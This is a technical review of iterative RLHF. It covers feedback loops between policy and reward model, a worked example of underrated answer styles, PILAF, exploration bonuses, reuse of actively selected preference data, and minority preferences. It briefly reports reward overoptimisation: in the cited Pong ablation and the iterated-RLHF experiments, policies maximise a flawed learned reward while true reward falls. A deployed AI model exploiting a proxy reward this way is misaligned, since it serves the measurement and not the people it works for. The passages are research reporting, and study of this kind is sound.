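Researchers call the chatbot in training the policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe the standard cycle:

1. The policy writes two or more answers to each prompt.
2. Annotators compare some of the resulting pairs.
3. Engineers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. They train the policy to score highly on the new reward model, and it writes the candidates for the next round.

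This cycle contains two feedback loops. In the policy loop, training changes which answers exist to be compared. In the selection loop, the reward model's estimates determine which of those answers the annotators see. If $\pi_t(A\mid x)$ is the policy's chance of writing answer $A$ in round $t$, and $s_t$ is the chance that the selection rule picks a pair once the policy has written it, the query distribution is

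$$q_t(x,A,B)\propto P(x)\;\pi_t(A\mid x)\,\pi_t(B\mid x)\;s_t(A,B\mid x).$$

Picking pairs at random makes $s_t$ constant, which stops the selection loop but not the policy loop. In a fixed pool, the selection loop alone caused the missed regions.

The policy loop can be very strong. A fully trained policy satisfies

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original chatbot and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose 20% of the original chatbot's answers include a worked example, and users like these answers exactly as much as the others. If the reward model scores them 0.5 too low, it predicts that they win 38% of comparisons instead of 50%. With $\beta=0.1$, that modest error cuts their share from 20% to 0.17%. In a round with one random pair for each of 1,000 prompts, the number of pairs that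 compare an answer with a worked example to one without falls from 320 to about 3.

Training may stop well short of this solution, so the real drop can be smaller. A selection rule can also reduce the drop. If the policy writes 16 answers per prompt, as in Asghari and colleagues' system, about 27 of the 1,000 prompts will have at least one answer with a worked example, and a rule that rates those answers as uncertain could pick all 27. But if the reward model assigns a high probability to those answers being worse, the rule may skip them too.

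### Four tries for a new style

The policy loop corrects some errors and preserves others. Suppose a new answer style has a true win rate of 0.5. The learner tries it in four comparisons and drops it if it wins at most once. The chance of dropping it is $(1+4)/16=5/16$, or about 31%. If the style survives, it appears in 96 more comparisons and wins about half of them.

| Wins in the first four | Chance | Estimate after four | Final estimate |
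|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 (dropped) |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.25 | 0.25 (dropped) |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.41 |

After four tries, the estimates are right on average because overestimates and underestimates balance. Later comparisons correct only the overestimates, because the learner keeps using the overrated styles but has stopped testing the underrated ones. Extra data therefore lowers the average estimate from 0.50 to 0.41.

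Better styles can fail in the same way. One that wins 60% of the time still has an 18% chance of winning at most one of its first four comparisons.

After one win in four comparisons, a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would estimate the style's win rate at 0.33, which is reasonable given so little evidence. The harm comes from stopping data collection at that point. If the learner waited for 20 comparisons and dropped the style only if it won five or fewer, the chance of wrongly dropping an average style would fall from 31% to 2%.

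Reward models are less fragile than this example because they share parameters across styles, and common styles get far more than four comparisons. The danger is greatest for styles that the original chatbot rarely produces and that are unlike its usual answers.

### Why fresh answers usually help

There is still a strong argument for letting the policy supply the questions, because the reward model has to be accurate on the answers the policy writes now. If the reward model is misspecified, more comparisons of the original chatbot's answers won't ensure this accuracy. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Ackermann and colleagues trained a policy against a reward model they never updated. The true reward rose at first, then fell as the reward model became less accurate on the policy's own choices.

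Fresh comparisons are especially good at exposing overrated answers because training makes such answers more common, so annotators soon see them and can reject them. This is the useful side of the asymmetry in the four-try example. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, argue more generally that training a policy produces hard examples for its reward model. However, their proof assumes most of what needs to be shown, namely that the training exposes the reward model's errors.

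Early work on RLHF supports collecting labels throughout training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They retrained the reward model while the policy played and annotators compared clips. In one ablation, they gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. This version used as many labels as the normal method, 5,500 per Atari game, and a program generated them from the game's true reward.

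The policies trained on this fixed dataset did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became extremely long. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximizing this part produced bizarre behavior. To make it less likely that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behavior from an untrained reward model, they also trained the Atari reward models on clips from an untrained policy before starting reinforcement learning. They then asked for labels more often early in training than later.

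Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain mathematically why fresh answers help. They measure coverage by dividing the variance of answers' features under the ideal policy by the variance under the current one, and taking the largest ratio in any direction. Suppose a feature appears in half of the ideal policy's answers but only 1% of the current policy's. The variances are 0.25 and 0.0099, a ratio of about 25. If one round of training raises the feature's share to 20%, the ratio falls to about 1.6, and the next batch of comparisons provides much more information about that feature.

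With large enough batches, the error provably shrinks by a constant factor each round. In the worst case, a learner restricted to the original chatbot's answers must quadruple the number of labels to halve its error. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the ideal policy, and that the judge answers according to the true preferences.

This theorem is compatible with the four-try example because it requires a batch large enough that the first update moves the policy towards the ideal one, and four comparisons of a rare style can't ensure that.

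### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the cycle for four rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the annotators, so its scores could serve as the true reward. They collected comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round and ran most settings eight times. The simulated annotator labelled a pair for every prompt, so the experiment tested feedback through the policy but not through the selection of which pairs to label.

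They varied what engineers carry from one round to the next.

| Carried forward | Options | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round, all rounds, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Using all rounds worked best, and the sample slightly beat the latest round |
| Reward models | The latest one, the average or lowest score of all, or their averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models, but combining scores helped more with larger ones |
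| Policy | Restart from the original, continue from the latest, or start partway between | Restarting was the most reliable |

When all comparisons were kept and the policy was restarted each round, the gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far from the original chatbot, but in later rounds it stayed positive at similar distances. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small gap remained after the fourth. The full score distributions also showed the two rewards diverging again at large distances in every round, which the averages partly hid.

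Keeping all the comparisons gave the reward model four times as much data by the last round, which could explain much of its advantage. Keeping old comparisons helped only slightly in the fixed-size sample, which is a fairer test of whether they are worth keeping.

Bad policies were harder to repair than bad reward models. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy, it didn't recover from early over-optimisation, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarted policies improved each round, even though the method of sampling old comparisons was the same. Starting partway between the latest policy and the restart point helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

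Even if repeated retraining settles down, it may settle on a mistake. Wolf and colleagues connect the cycle to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later learn from. Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of answers that results from training a policy on a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The reward model is performatively stable if

$$\phi_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(x,y,\phi),$$

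so refitting it to the answers it has caused gives the same reward model again. This condition concerns only the answers that the policy writes. A reward model can be stable because it rates a style so low that the policy never uses it. Nor does retraining necessarily converge. The standard guarantee requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the answers, and Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally violates this.

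### Retraining without new labels

Some methods update the reward model on the policy's latest answers without new human judgments. Wang and colleagues have the reward model estimate the average score for each prompt. It then labels answers that score well above that average as good and those well below it as bad, and trains on these labels. This raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%.

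A similar approach, which adds synthetic labels to the policy's answers, did less well when Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented it. It did worse than ordinary RLHF in three of the four settings they compared. In the main summarisation test, its win rate was 57.1%, about six points below ordinary RLHF, and its results varied much more between runs.

A reward model can confirm its own errors, because if it rates a bad answer highly, its own label won't reveal the mistake. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) examines a more direct version of this problem, in which a policy derives its reward from how often it gives each answer. When its most common answer is wrong, greater confidence makes the error larger. Outside labels prevent this for answers the policy still writes, but they can't correct its errors about answers it has stopped writing.

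How engineers pair the new answers may also matter. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates updates of the policy and the reward model over two rounds. The policy did better when the reward model trained on a mixture of self-labelled answers and comparisons between the updated and previous policies than when it trained on either alone.

### Does diversity fall?

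If underrated styles disappear, the policy's answers should become less varied. Wolf and colleagues report that the policy's entropy fell when they kept training the latest policy, but they did not measure the variety of its answers directly.

Entropy can be a poor measure of output diversity. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) studies image generators whose entropy is constant because it depends on a fixed schedule of random noise. Repeated training on their own images still narrowed their output to a small range of high-scoring images. The study attributes this to sampling from the previous policy, because the next update then omits kinds of images that the policy hasn't explored.

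A drop in diversity doesn't prove that a preference loop caused it, either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks diversity in two families of language models through successive training stages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, had already removed 62% of the base model's diversity in one family and 38% in the other. DPO then removed more from the second family than from the first, where it slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks. To measure the loop's effect, an engineer has to compare diversity between rounds, not just between the base model and the finished chatbot.

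### PILAF

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the policy writes the answers for annotators to compare. They work mainly with DPO, where the policy itself implies a score for each answer, $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. For each prompt:

1. With probability one half, the policy $\pi$ writes both answers as usual.
2. Otherwise, one answer comes from $\pi^+\propto\pi\,e^{r}$ and the other from $\pi^-\propto\pi\,e^{-r}$.
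3. An annotator compares the two answers, and DPO trains on the result.

The $\pi^+$ version goes slightly further in the direction that training has already taken, and the $\pi^-$ version goes slightly back towards the original chatbot. The software produces them by adjusting the policy's raw scores $h$ for the next word, using $(1+\beta)h-\beta h_{\text{ref}}$ for $\pi^+$ and $(1-\beta)h+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$ for $\pi^-$.

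The purpose is to make each DPO update point in the direction that most increases the true reward, minus the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Let $\Delta$ be the predicted difference in score between two answers, $\Delta^*$ the true difference and $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. The DPO correction for this pair is proportional to

$$\sigma(\Delta^*)-\sigma(\Delta)\approx p(1-p)\,(\Delta^*-\Delta),$$

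while the ideal update needs $\Delta^*-\Delta$. Ordinary sampling therefore gives too little influence to pairs with a large predicted gap. In the exact version of the method, PILAF makes each pair more common by a factor proportional to

$$1+\frac{e^{\Delta}+e^{-\Delta}}{2}=\frac{1}{2p(1-p)},$$

which cancels the unwanted $p(1-p)$. A pair with a 90% favourite gets 2.8 times the boost of an even pair. So PILAF moves the sample towards clear predicted winners, the opposite of what uncertainty-based selection does.

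The derivation assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and ignores second-order errors. A separate proof of statistical efficiency also assumes that the model class contains the true reward. The practical version omits some normalising factors, which has little effect if $\beta$ is small.

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to simulate the annotator. In the second round of DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. It ended with an average reward of −9.80 and a KL divergence of 25.0 from the original chatbot, compared with −10.16 and 35.2 for ordinary sampling. When they collected new labels at every training step, the rewards were almost equal (−4.88 and −4.96), but PILAF again stayed closer to the original. PILAF needs about 1.5 times as much computation to write each pair of responses.

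PILAF adds few samples of a style that the policy has almost stopped producing. For example, $\pi^-$ raises the share of answers with worked examples from 0.17% to only 0.28%.

### Exploration bonuses

Ordinary iterative training tries unusual answers only when the policy happens to write them. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes this as passive exploration. The alternative is optimism, which means rating options higher when there is less evidence about them. In the four-try example, suppose the learner adds $1/\sqrt n$ to a style's estimated win rate after $n$ comparisons. A style with one win in four then scores $0.25+0.5=0.75$ and a style with 50 wins in 100 scores $0.5+0.1=0.6$, so the learner would try the unlucky style again.

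Counting trials isn't practical for whole answers, because a chatbot rarely writes the same long answer twice. As *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, recent methods instead add a bonus to the training objective. In Li and colleagues' notation, the reward model minimises

$$L_{\text{BT}}(r)-\kappa\,L_{\text{bonus}}(r),$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bonus.

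An earlier proposal used the highest penalised reward that any policy could obtain from the reward model as a bonus, meant to raise the scores of untested answers. Li and colleagues proved that under the usual KL penalty, this bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus. Adding ten points to every score raises the bonus by ten but changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the policy. With several other penalties, the bonus favours answers that the original chatbot already writes often. Published systems had avoided the problem because of approximations in their code, not because of their underlying theory.

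In one of the simplest versions of Li and colleagues' replacement, the bonus is

$$L_{\text{bonus}}=-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

Its derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ is $-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so it most strongly lowers the probability of the answers the original chatbot writes most often, leaving more probability for rare ones. In practice, they apply it only to answers that lost their comparisons, so that preferred answers keep gaining probability.

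The experiment ran for three rounds with simulated annotators. Under the KL penalty, Llama models trained with three versions of the bonus won 74.3% to 75.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 73.1% without a bonus. The gains for a Mistral model were 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. With the bonus, the policy wrote more answers that were rare under the original model, but the variety of its wording barely changed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 without the bonus and 0.269 to 0.274 with it.

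The bonus helped more where good answers were hard to find. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models only on mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. Models trained with the bonus solved 62% to 63% of test problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 57% for a model trained without it.

The method assumes that an answer is underexplored if the original chatbot seldom writes it. But answers can be rare because they are bad, and an answer that was common at first can become rare after an unlucky round. The original chatbot included worked examples in 20% of its answers, so they are still counted as familiar when the bonus is calculated, even after the policy has nearly stopped writing them. Li and colleagues allow later versions of the policy to replace the original, which would help identify such cases.

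Engineers could also keep these answers in the pool by having the original chatbot write one answer in every pair. Feng and colleagues tested this with a modified DPO loss that includes an exploration term. The combination ranked second of four methods, behind PILAF, on true reward minus the KL penalty when they collected labels in rounds, but last when they collected them at every step.

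## Reusing actively chosen data to train a different model

Preference labels usually stay in use after the model that selected the comparisons is replaced, because new labels cost money. A company that replaces its chatbot or reward model then trains the new model on comparisons that the earlier one selected. Outsiders can do the same with public data. *DCRM* (2025) notes that preference datasets built from one model's answers can also train a different base model.

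Sometimes the two models differ from the start. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog point out that the final model may be too slow to retrain after every batch, so a faster one picks the questions. Engineers may also choose the final model only after collecting the data.

Actively chosen data can be less useful for training a different model because the selection rule picks questions that are informative for one particular model. *ActiveDPO* (2025) does this deliberately, using the language model being trained to select comparisons that suit it. Suppose an old reward model was uncertain whether people like bulleted lists, so 2,000 queries went to that question. A successor that already predicts this well from its pretraining would gain little from those answers, and the dataset may contain none on the questions that are difficult for it.

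Data chosen by model $A$ are reusable by model $B$ if $B$ does better with them, on average over repeated runs, than with an equally large random sample:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{performance of } B \text{ trained on } S_A\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[\text{performance of } B \text{ trained on } S_{\text{random}}\big].$$

This is easier than matching the data that would have been selected using $B$ itself. Many experiments include only that stricter comparison or a comparison with the full dataset, and neither shows whether the data are reusable.

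### Transfer between older text classifiers

The best-known experiments are in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* by Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018). The experiments used three classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM) working from word counts, a convolutional network (CNN), and a BiLSTM, which reads text in both directions. Each classifier selected texts from four datasets: film reviews, product reviews, questions sorted by type, and statements labelled objective or subjective. The selection rules were predictive uncertainty and two measures of disagreement. Lowell and colleagues then trained each classifier on each of the other classifiers' selections and compared its accuracy with that of the same classifier trained on random texts, with 10% and then 20% of the pool labelled. They averaged each result over ten runs.

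Training on data selected by another model beat training on randomly selected data in 48 of 128 comparisons, tied in 5 and lost in 75. When the classifiers trained on data they had selected themselves, they beat random selection in 39 of 64 comparisons. The table breaks down these counts.

| Model trained | Wins with its own selections | Wins with another model's | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
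| SVM | 10 of 16 | 20 of 48 | 4 | 24 |
| CNN | 19 of 24 | 19 of 40 | 1 | 20 |
| BiLSTM | 10 of 24 | 9 of 40 | 0 | 31 |

The harm from reuse is clearest for the CNN, whose win rate fell from 79% to 48%. Reuse explains only part of the BiLSTM's poor results, because active selection usually did worse than random selection even when the BiLSTM had chosen the texts itself.

Most of the differences were under two percentage points, but some losses were large. On product reviews, a CNN trained on texts chosen by a committee of BiLSTMs reached 65.2%, compared with 74.1% when trained on random texts. The 128 trials are not independent, because the 20% samples contain the 10% samples.

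Lowell and colleagues got a very different result for named entity recognition, where a program marks the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. Using two models and two datasets, they trained each model on data chosen for the other. The reused data beat randomly selected data in 15 of 16 comparisons and tied in the remaining one. This may be because sentences full of unusual names are useful to any program that has to find names.

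### Correct weights on too few answers

Beygelzimer and colleagues suggested that importance weights would make actively chosen data reusable. The weighted error is an unbiased estimate of any model's error, including a model built after the learner chose its queries. Van Tulder and Loog accept this but argue that it doesn't guarantee reusability. The weights correct how much each region counts in total, but they can't add detail where the learner collected few answers.

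Suppose an old reward model can't detect bugs and confidently predicts that people prefer the longer of two programs. In 2% of comparisons the longer program has a bug, and annotators choose the shorter one 80% of the time. Because the model is confident about these comparisons too, the selection rule rarely selects them for annotation. The table compares the average result of passing 10,000 candidates through the rule with that of 1,000 random queries.

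| Kind of comparison | Candidates | Chance of selection | Answers | Weight | Weighted total | Answers in random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 3,000 | 31% | 930 | 3.2 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Clear winner | 6,800 | 1% | 68 | 100 | 6,800 | 680 |
| Longer program has a bug | 200 | 1% | 2 | 100 | 200 | 20 |

The weighted totals match the pool, so the weights are correct. But a successor model that can detect bugs has only about two answers from which to learn what people think of bugs, and 13% of the time it has none. Most of its answers about buggy programs will favour the shorter program only about two thirds of the time, compared with over 99% of the time for a random sample of the same size.

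A large enough sample would solve the problem. With ten times as many candidates, the successor would have about 20 answers on buggy programs, but the company would have to pay for 10,000 labels.

Van Tulder and Loog demonstrated the same effect with four clusters of points on a line. The clusters alternated between positive and negative labels, and each of the two outer clusters held 1% of the points. A linear classifier, which can draw only one boundary, did best by separating the two large clusters and misclassifying the small ones, so it mostly queried points near the middle. The successor was an SVM flexible enough to classify all four clusters correctly. With few labels, it did worse when trained on the weighted active sample than on a random one, and the gap narrowed as labels accumulated.

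Large weights also make training less stable. In another artificial dataset, van Tulder and Loog surrounded two dense clusters with a thin ring of outliers. A single heavily weighted outlier could distort the successor's boundary. With 10,000 candidates, the successor's error was 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for a random sample. They had to tune the number of outliers carefully to produce this effect, so it may be uncommon.

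Reusing actively chosen data gave mixed results on four existing datasets, where a linear model selected the data and six other kinds of model were trained on it. On an Arabic handwriting task, one type of SVM did better with the weighted active data than with random data, and another did about equally well with either. Both did much worse with data chosen by plain uncertainty sampling than with random data. Removing the weights improved the results on simulated lung cancer data, but on the other datasets reuse worked only with the weights.

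Van Tulder and Loog also asked what would guarantee reusability on every possible problem. They argue that at least two conditions are necessary:

- The selecting model must be able to represent every solution available to the successor.
- The successor must be able to represent the selecting model's best solution.

A more capable successor violates the first condition, because it can represent patterns that the old model couldn't. Even meeting both conditions isn't sufficient when the number of labels is limited. The only sufficient condition the researchers found requires the two models to be nearly identical. However, a guarantee for every problem is a strict standard, and data that fails it can still be reusable on most real tasks.

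### Pretrained models transfer better

Later language models share much of their pretraining, so similar cases might be informative for each of them. In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) swapped data between three of these models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used four text classification datasets and three selection rules, and repeated each experiment with 20 different starting samples.

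Over the whole process of collecting 1,500 labels, reused data did significantly better than random data in 40 of 72 combinations and significantly worse in 17. Excluding results from before the first 500 labels, it did significantly better in 56 and significantly worse in 5. Reuse therefore became safer as the dataset grew. Models trained on their own selections still did better, beating random selection in 25 of 36 combinations over the whole process.

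The selection rule mattered more than the pair of models. Data chosen by predictive entropy did better than random data in 10 of 24 transfers and worse in 11. Data chosen by BADGE, which selects cases that are both uncertain and different from one another, did better in 20 and worse in 2. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that entropy first picks clusters of similar cases, and that these clusters vary from model to model. BADGE spreads its queries along the whole boundary between classes, which is similar for all three models. Transfer worked better when the two models would have selected similar texts in a similar order, but the correlations were weak, between 0.11 and 0.38 in absolute value.

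*Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) concludes that neither BERT nor ELECTRA can replace the other as the model that selects training data on CoNLL-2003, one of the two entity recognition datasets on which Lowell and colleagues found that reuse worked. Both findings can be true, because data selected by another model can be better than random data but worse than data the model selects for itself.

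### Tests on preference data

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report the strongest positive result for preference data. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a separate reward model to choose 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the dataset, then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on them with DPO. In all four combinations of model and dataset, models trained on the chosen pairs had win rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained on random pairs, after adjusting for answer length.

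The chosen pairs also worked better than the full dataset for one Mistral and two Qwen models, and for three alternatives to DPO. For the Mistral and Qwen models, Deng and colleagues didn't report results for a random subset of the same size, so those results don't show reusability in the strict sense. Random subsets can also beat the full dataset, as in their summarisation test, where 2,000 random pairs gave a win rate of 46.5%, against 36.8% for the full dataset.

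Their method also differs from active learning in that it filters pairs that already have labels, keeping those where both scoring models clearly agree with the label. This removes mistaken labels, which would harm almost any successor. An active learner has to choose pairs before they are labeled, and it often chooses near-ties. When Deng and colleagues trained on pairs that the separate reward model scored almost equally, the model did worse than with random pairs on all three datasets. Near-ties according to a small model of the same type as the trained one also did worse than random pairs, so the mismatch between models can't be the main cause.

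The amount of difficult data a model can use depends on its size. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, sorted about 7,000 labelled pairs from easy to hard and looked for the point where adding harder pairs stopped helping. That point came at 64% of the data for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and at 81% for one with 14 billion. A company that discards everything too hard for its current small model may therefore throw away about a fifth of the data that a larger successor could use.

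Gao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs sorted by a 3-billion-parameter one. This helped, though slightly less than sorting them with the larger model itself. The result makes sense because they also found that models from several families learn the same examples in a similar order.

Learned weights can also transfer between models. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, weights learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also helped a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Both models have the same target domain, which makes this transfer easier than reuse for an unknown purpose.

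Two tests outside preference learning had worse results. In *SoTA with Less* (2025), models with 7 and 72 billion parameters each selected visual reasoning problems of suitable difficulty. When the researchers trained each model on the other's set, it improved much less than it did on its own. Some problems that were easy for the small model were hard for the large one.

*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that chose training examples for mathematics. In the main tests, training on these examples made Qwen 12 points more accurate than training on random ones. A Mistral model trained on subsets chosen by Qwen scored about 40%, against 43% with random examples. That gap is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, about 4 points, so the result shows only that Qwen's large benefit didn't carry over to Mistral.

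Changing the training method can also matter, even when the base model stays the same. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, always pairing an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model produced the best data for DPO, but much worse data than random pairing for training a reward model.

None of these studies tests the case that matters most here, in which one model chooses preference queries by uncertainty before anyone labels them, a different model trains on the answers, and the result is compared with training on an equally large random sample. The text classification results suggest that reuse would often work for large datasets with varied queries, but they aren't strong enough evidence to assume that it would.

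### What to record for later users

A few records would make reuse safer, and engineers can keep most of them cheaply if they start when they collect the data.

Saving each query's selection probability lets later users calculate importance weights. These probabilities don't help if the rule always took the top-scoring candidates, so engineers should also save the scores. If language models wrote the candidate answers, engineers should record which model wrote each one and with what settings.

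A data release should state the exact version of the selecting model, the selection rule and the round in which each query was asked. These details help later users judge which answers the selecting model would already have predicted confidently. The release should also include the initial random queries and every later round, because leaving out answers that influenced the selection can bias even a Bayesian analysis that could otherwise ignore the selection rule.

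The rejected pool, the candidates that the learner considered but didn't ask about, shows what the dataset lacks. In the example with buggy programs, someone who had only the answers would estimate that such cases make up 0.2% of use, while the pool shows they make up 2%. A later user can also run the successor's selection rule on the pool, check how much its choices overlap with the old ones, and pay for labels where they differ. If privacy rules prevent a company from releasing users' prompts, it could still publish how many candidates of each kind it rejected.

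A portion of queries chosen at random and marked as such is the most useful of all, because it lets an engineer test reusability directly. The engineer trains the successor once on random answers and once on the same number of actively chosen ones, then compares the two versions on random comparisons left out of both. If they disagree on 10% of 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one percentage point. A test of that size can detect a failure like the CNN's nine-point loss on product reviews, but can't reliably detect the differences of a point or less that were common in Lowell and colleagues' experiments. Without the marks, a later user can't separate the random answers from the rest and would have to pay for new ones.

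## People and groups that active selection under-represents

A reward model can predict comparisons well on average and still consistently mispredict the same people's preferences. Which people are affected depends both on whose preferences are sampled and on which topics and dialects appear in the questions. A selection rule can skew either one, even if the pool is balanced.

### Whose answers, and about what

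Suppose half the prompts in a pool are in standard English and half are in a dialect, and the reward model learned mostly from standard English. The model makes confident predictions about the dialect anyway, so it rates only 10% of the dialect comparisons as near-ties, compared with 30% of the standard ones. A rule that picks only near-ties then takes 75% of its queries from standard English. If unfamiliar wording led to more near-ties instead, the rule would select more dialect comparisons than standard ones.

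The choice of annotators can under-represent a group even when the choice of prompts does not. If hard comparisons go to specialists, as in the earlier example, and few of them speak the dialect, the dataset can contain many dialect prompts but very few dialect speakers' opinions. Dialect speakers might also supply half of all the answers but see only questions on which everyone agrees, in which case the data wouldn't show how their preferences differ.

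The people whom active selection under-represents don't have to share a dialect or any other visible trait. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) defines minority users as those whose choices match the majority vote less than half the time.

### When 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference for an answer as the average of each person's probability of choosing it. If 80% of people always prefer A on one kind of question and 20% always prefer B, the population's preference for A is 0.8.

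Suppose 80% of people always choose A over B and the other 20% always choose B. A single reward model trained on their answers scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ and predicts a 0.8 chance of A for everyone. This prediction is perfectly calibrated for the population, so a test on pooled answers won't reveal a problem, but it doesn't describe any individual. An engineer who uses the model to guess each person's choice will guess A every time, which is right for everyone in the majority and wrong for everyone in the minority.

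Training a chatbot on these scores makes the imbalance more extreme. With the earlier penalty strength of $\beta=0.1$, a chatbot that wrote the two equally often before training would almost never write B once fully trained.

The usual selection rules respond to this question in different ways, and none of them helps the minority:

- Ensemble disagreement falls to almost nothing. After 1,000 answers, every member predicts about 0.8, so the rule moves on to other questions.
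- Expected information gain also falls, to about 0.0007 bits per answer, because another answer barely changes the estimate of 0.8.
- Predictive entropy stays at 0.72 bits however many answers arrive. A question on which 95% of people agree has only 0.29 bits, so the entropy rule keeps returning to the divided question and learns nothing new.

Houlsby and colleagues worried about this failure. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) describes it in image classification, where selecting by entropy favoured pictures of partly hidden characters.

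### Giving the model room for different people

More answers don't help because the model has no way to express that people differ. One remedy is to learn a few shared reward functions and give each person their own mixture of them. In the version that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses, person $n$'s reward for an answer $y$ is

$$r_n(y)=\sum_{k=1}^K w_{nk}V_k(y),\qquad w_{nk}\ge0,\quad \sum_k w_{nk}=1,$$

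where the functions $V_k$ are common to everyone and the weights $w_{nk}$ belong to the person.

In the example, one function would favour A and another would favour B. Before asking someone new, the learner gives them an 80% chance of being an A-lover, so their answer provides 0.72 bits of information. Asking the same person the same question again provides none, because people in this example are consistent. Under the information-gain rule, the learner therefore starts asking new people. If A-lovers and B-lovers also differ on other questions, one answer also helps predict that person's answers to those.

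Giving each group its own parameter changes the selection in a similar way. Suppose the learner knows which of two groups each person belongs to and estimates a separate rate for each group. It has 800 answers from the larger group and 200 from the smaller. Unless a group is unanimous, the value of one more answer for estimating its rate is roughly proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers the group has already given. An answer from the smaller group is then about four times as valuable, so the rule selects people from that group until the counts are about equal.

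To fit individual parameters, the learner needs several answers from each person. If everyone were inconsistent and chose A 80% of the time, single answers from 1,000 people would look like those in the example. Asking everyone twice would separate the two cases, because each person's answers would always match if people had lasting preferences, but only $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time if everyone were inconsistent. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when preference data can tell these cases apart, and adds that a forced choice between two options may also hide people who have no preference.

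Ensemble disagreement also means something different when the ensemble models diverse people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set of reward functions that together explain conflicting judgments, without knowing who gave which answer. For the 80/20 question, four functions out of five could score A higher and the fifth B. This disagreement correctly reflects the split among people and will never shrink, so a rule that treated it as ignorance would keep selecting the same question, as the entropy rule does. The learner has to separate uncertainty about what a type of person wants from uncertainty about which type it is dealing with. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses different queries for the two.

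### Experiments on group error

Most experiments on active selection and group error use classification, where each item has one correct label. Active selection reduces group error in some of these experiments and increases it in others.

Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, trained networks to tell pictures of the letter "a" from pictures of "d", with each picture's letter in red or blue. In one dataset, one colour was rare. In the other, each letter usually had its own colour, so the network could learn the colour instead of the shape. They compared selection by expected information gain with random selection after labelling 10% of the pictures.

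Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, used coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicted the label one way in 90% of the pool and the opposite way in the other 10%. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of colour and label.

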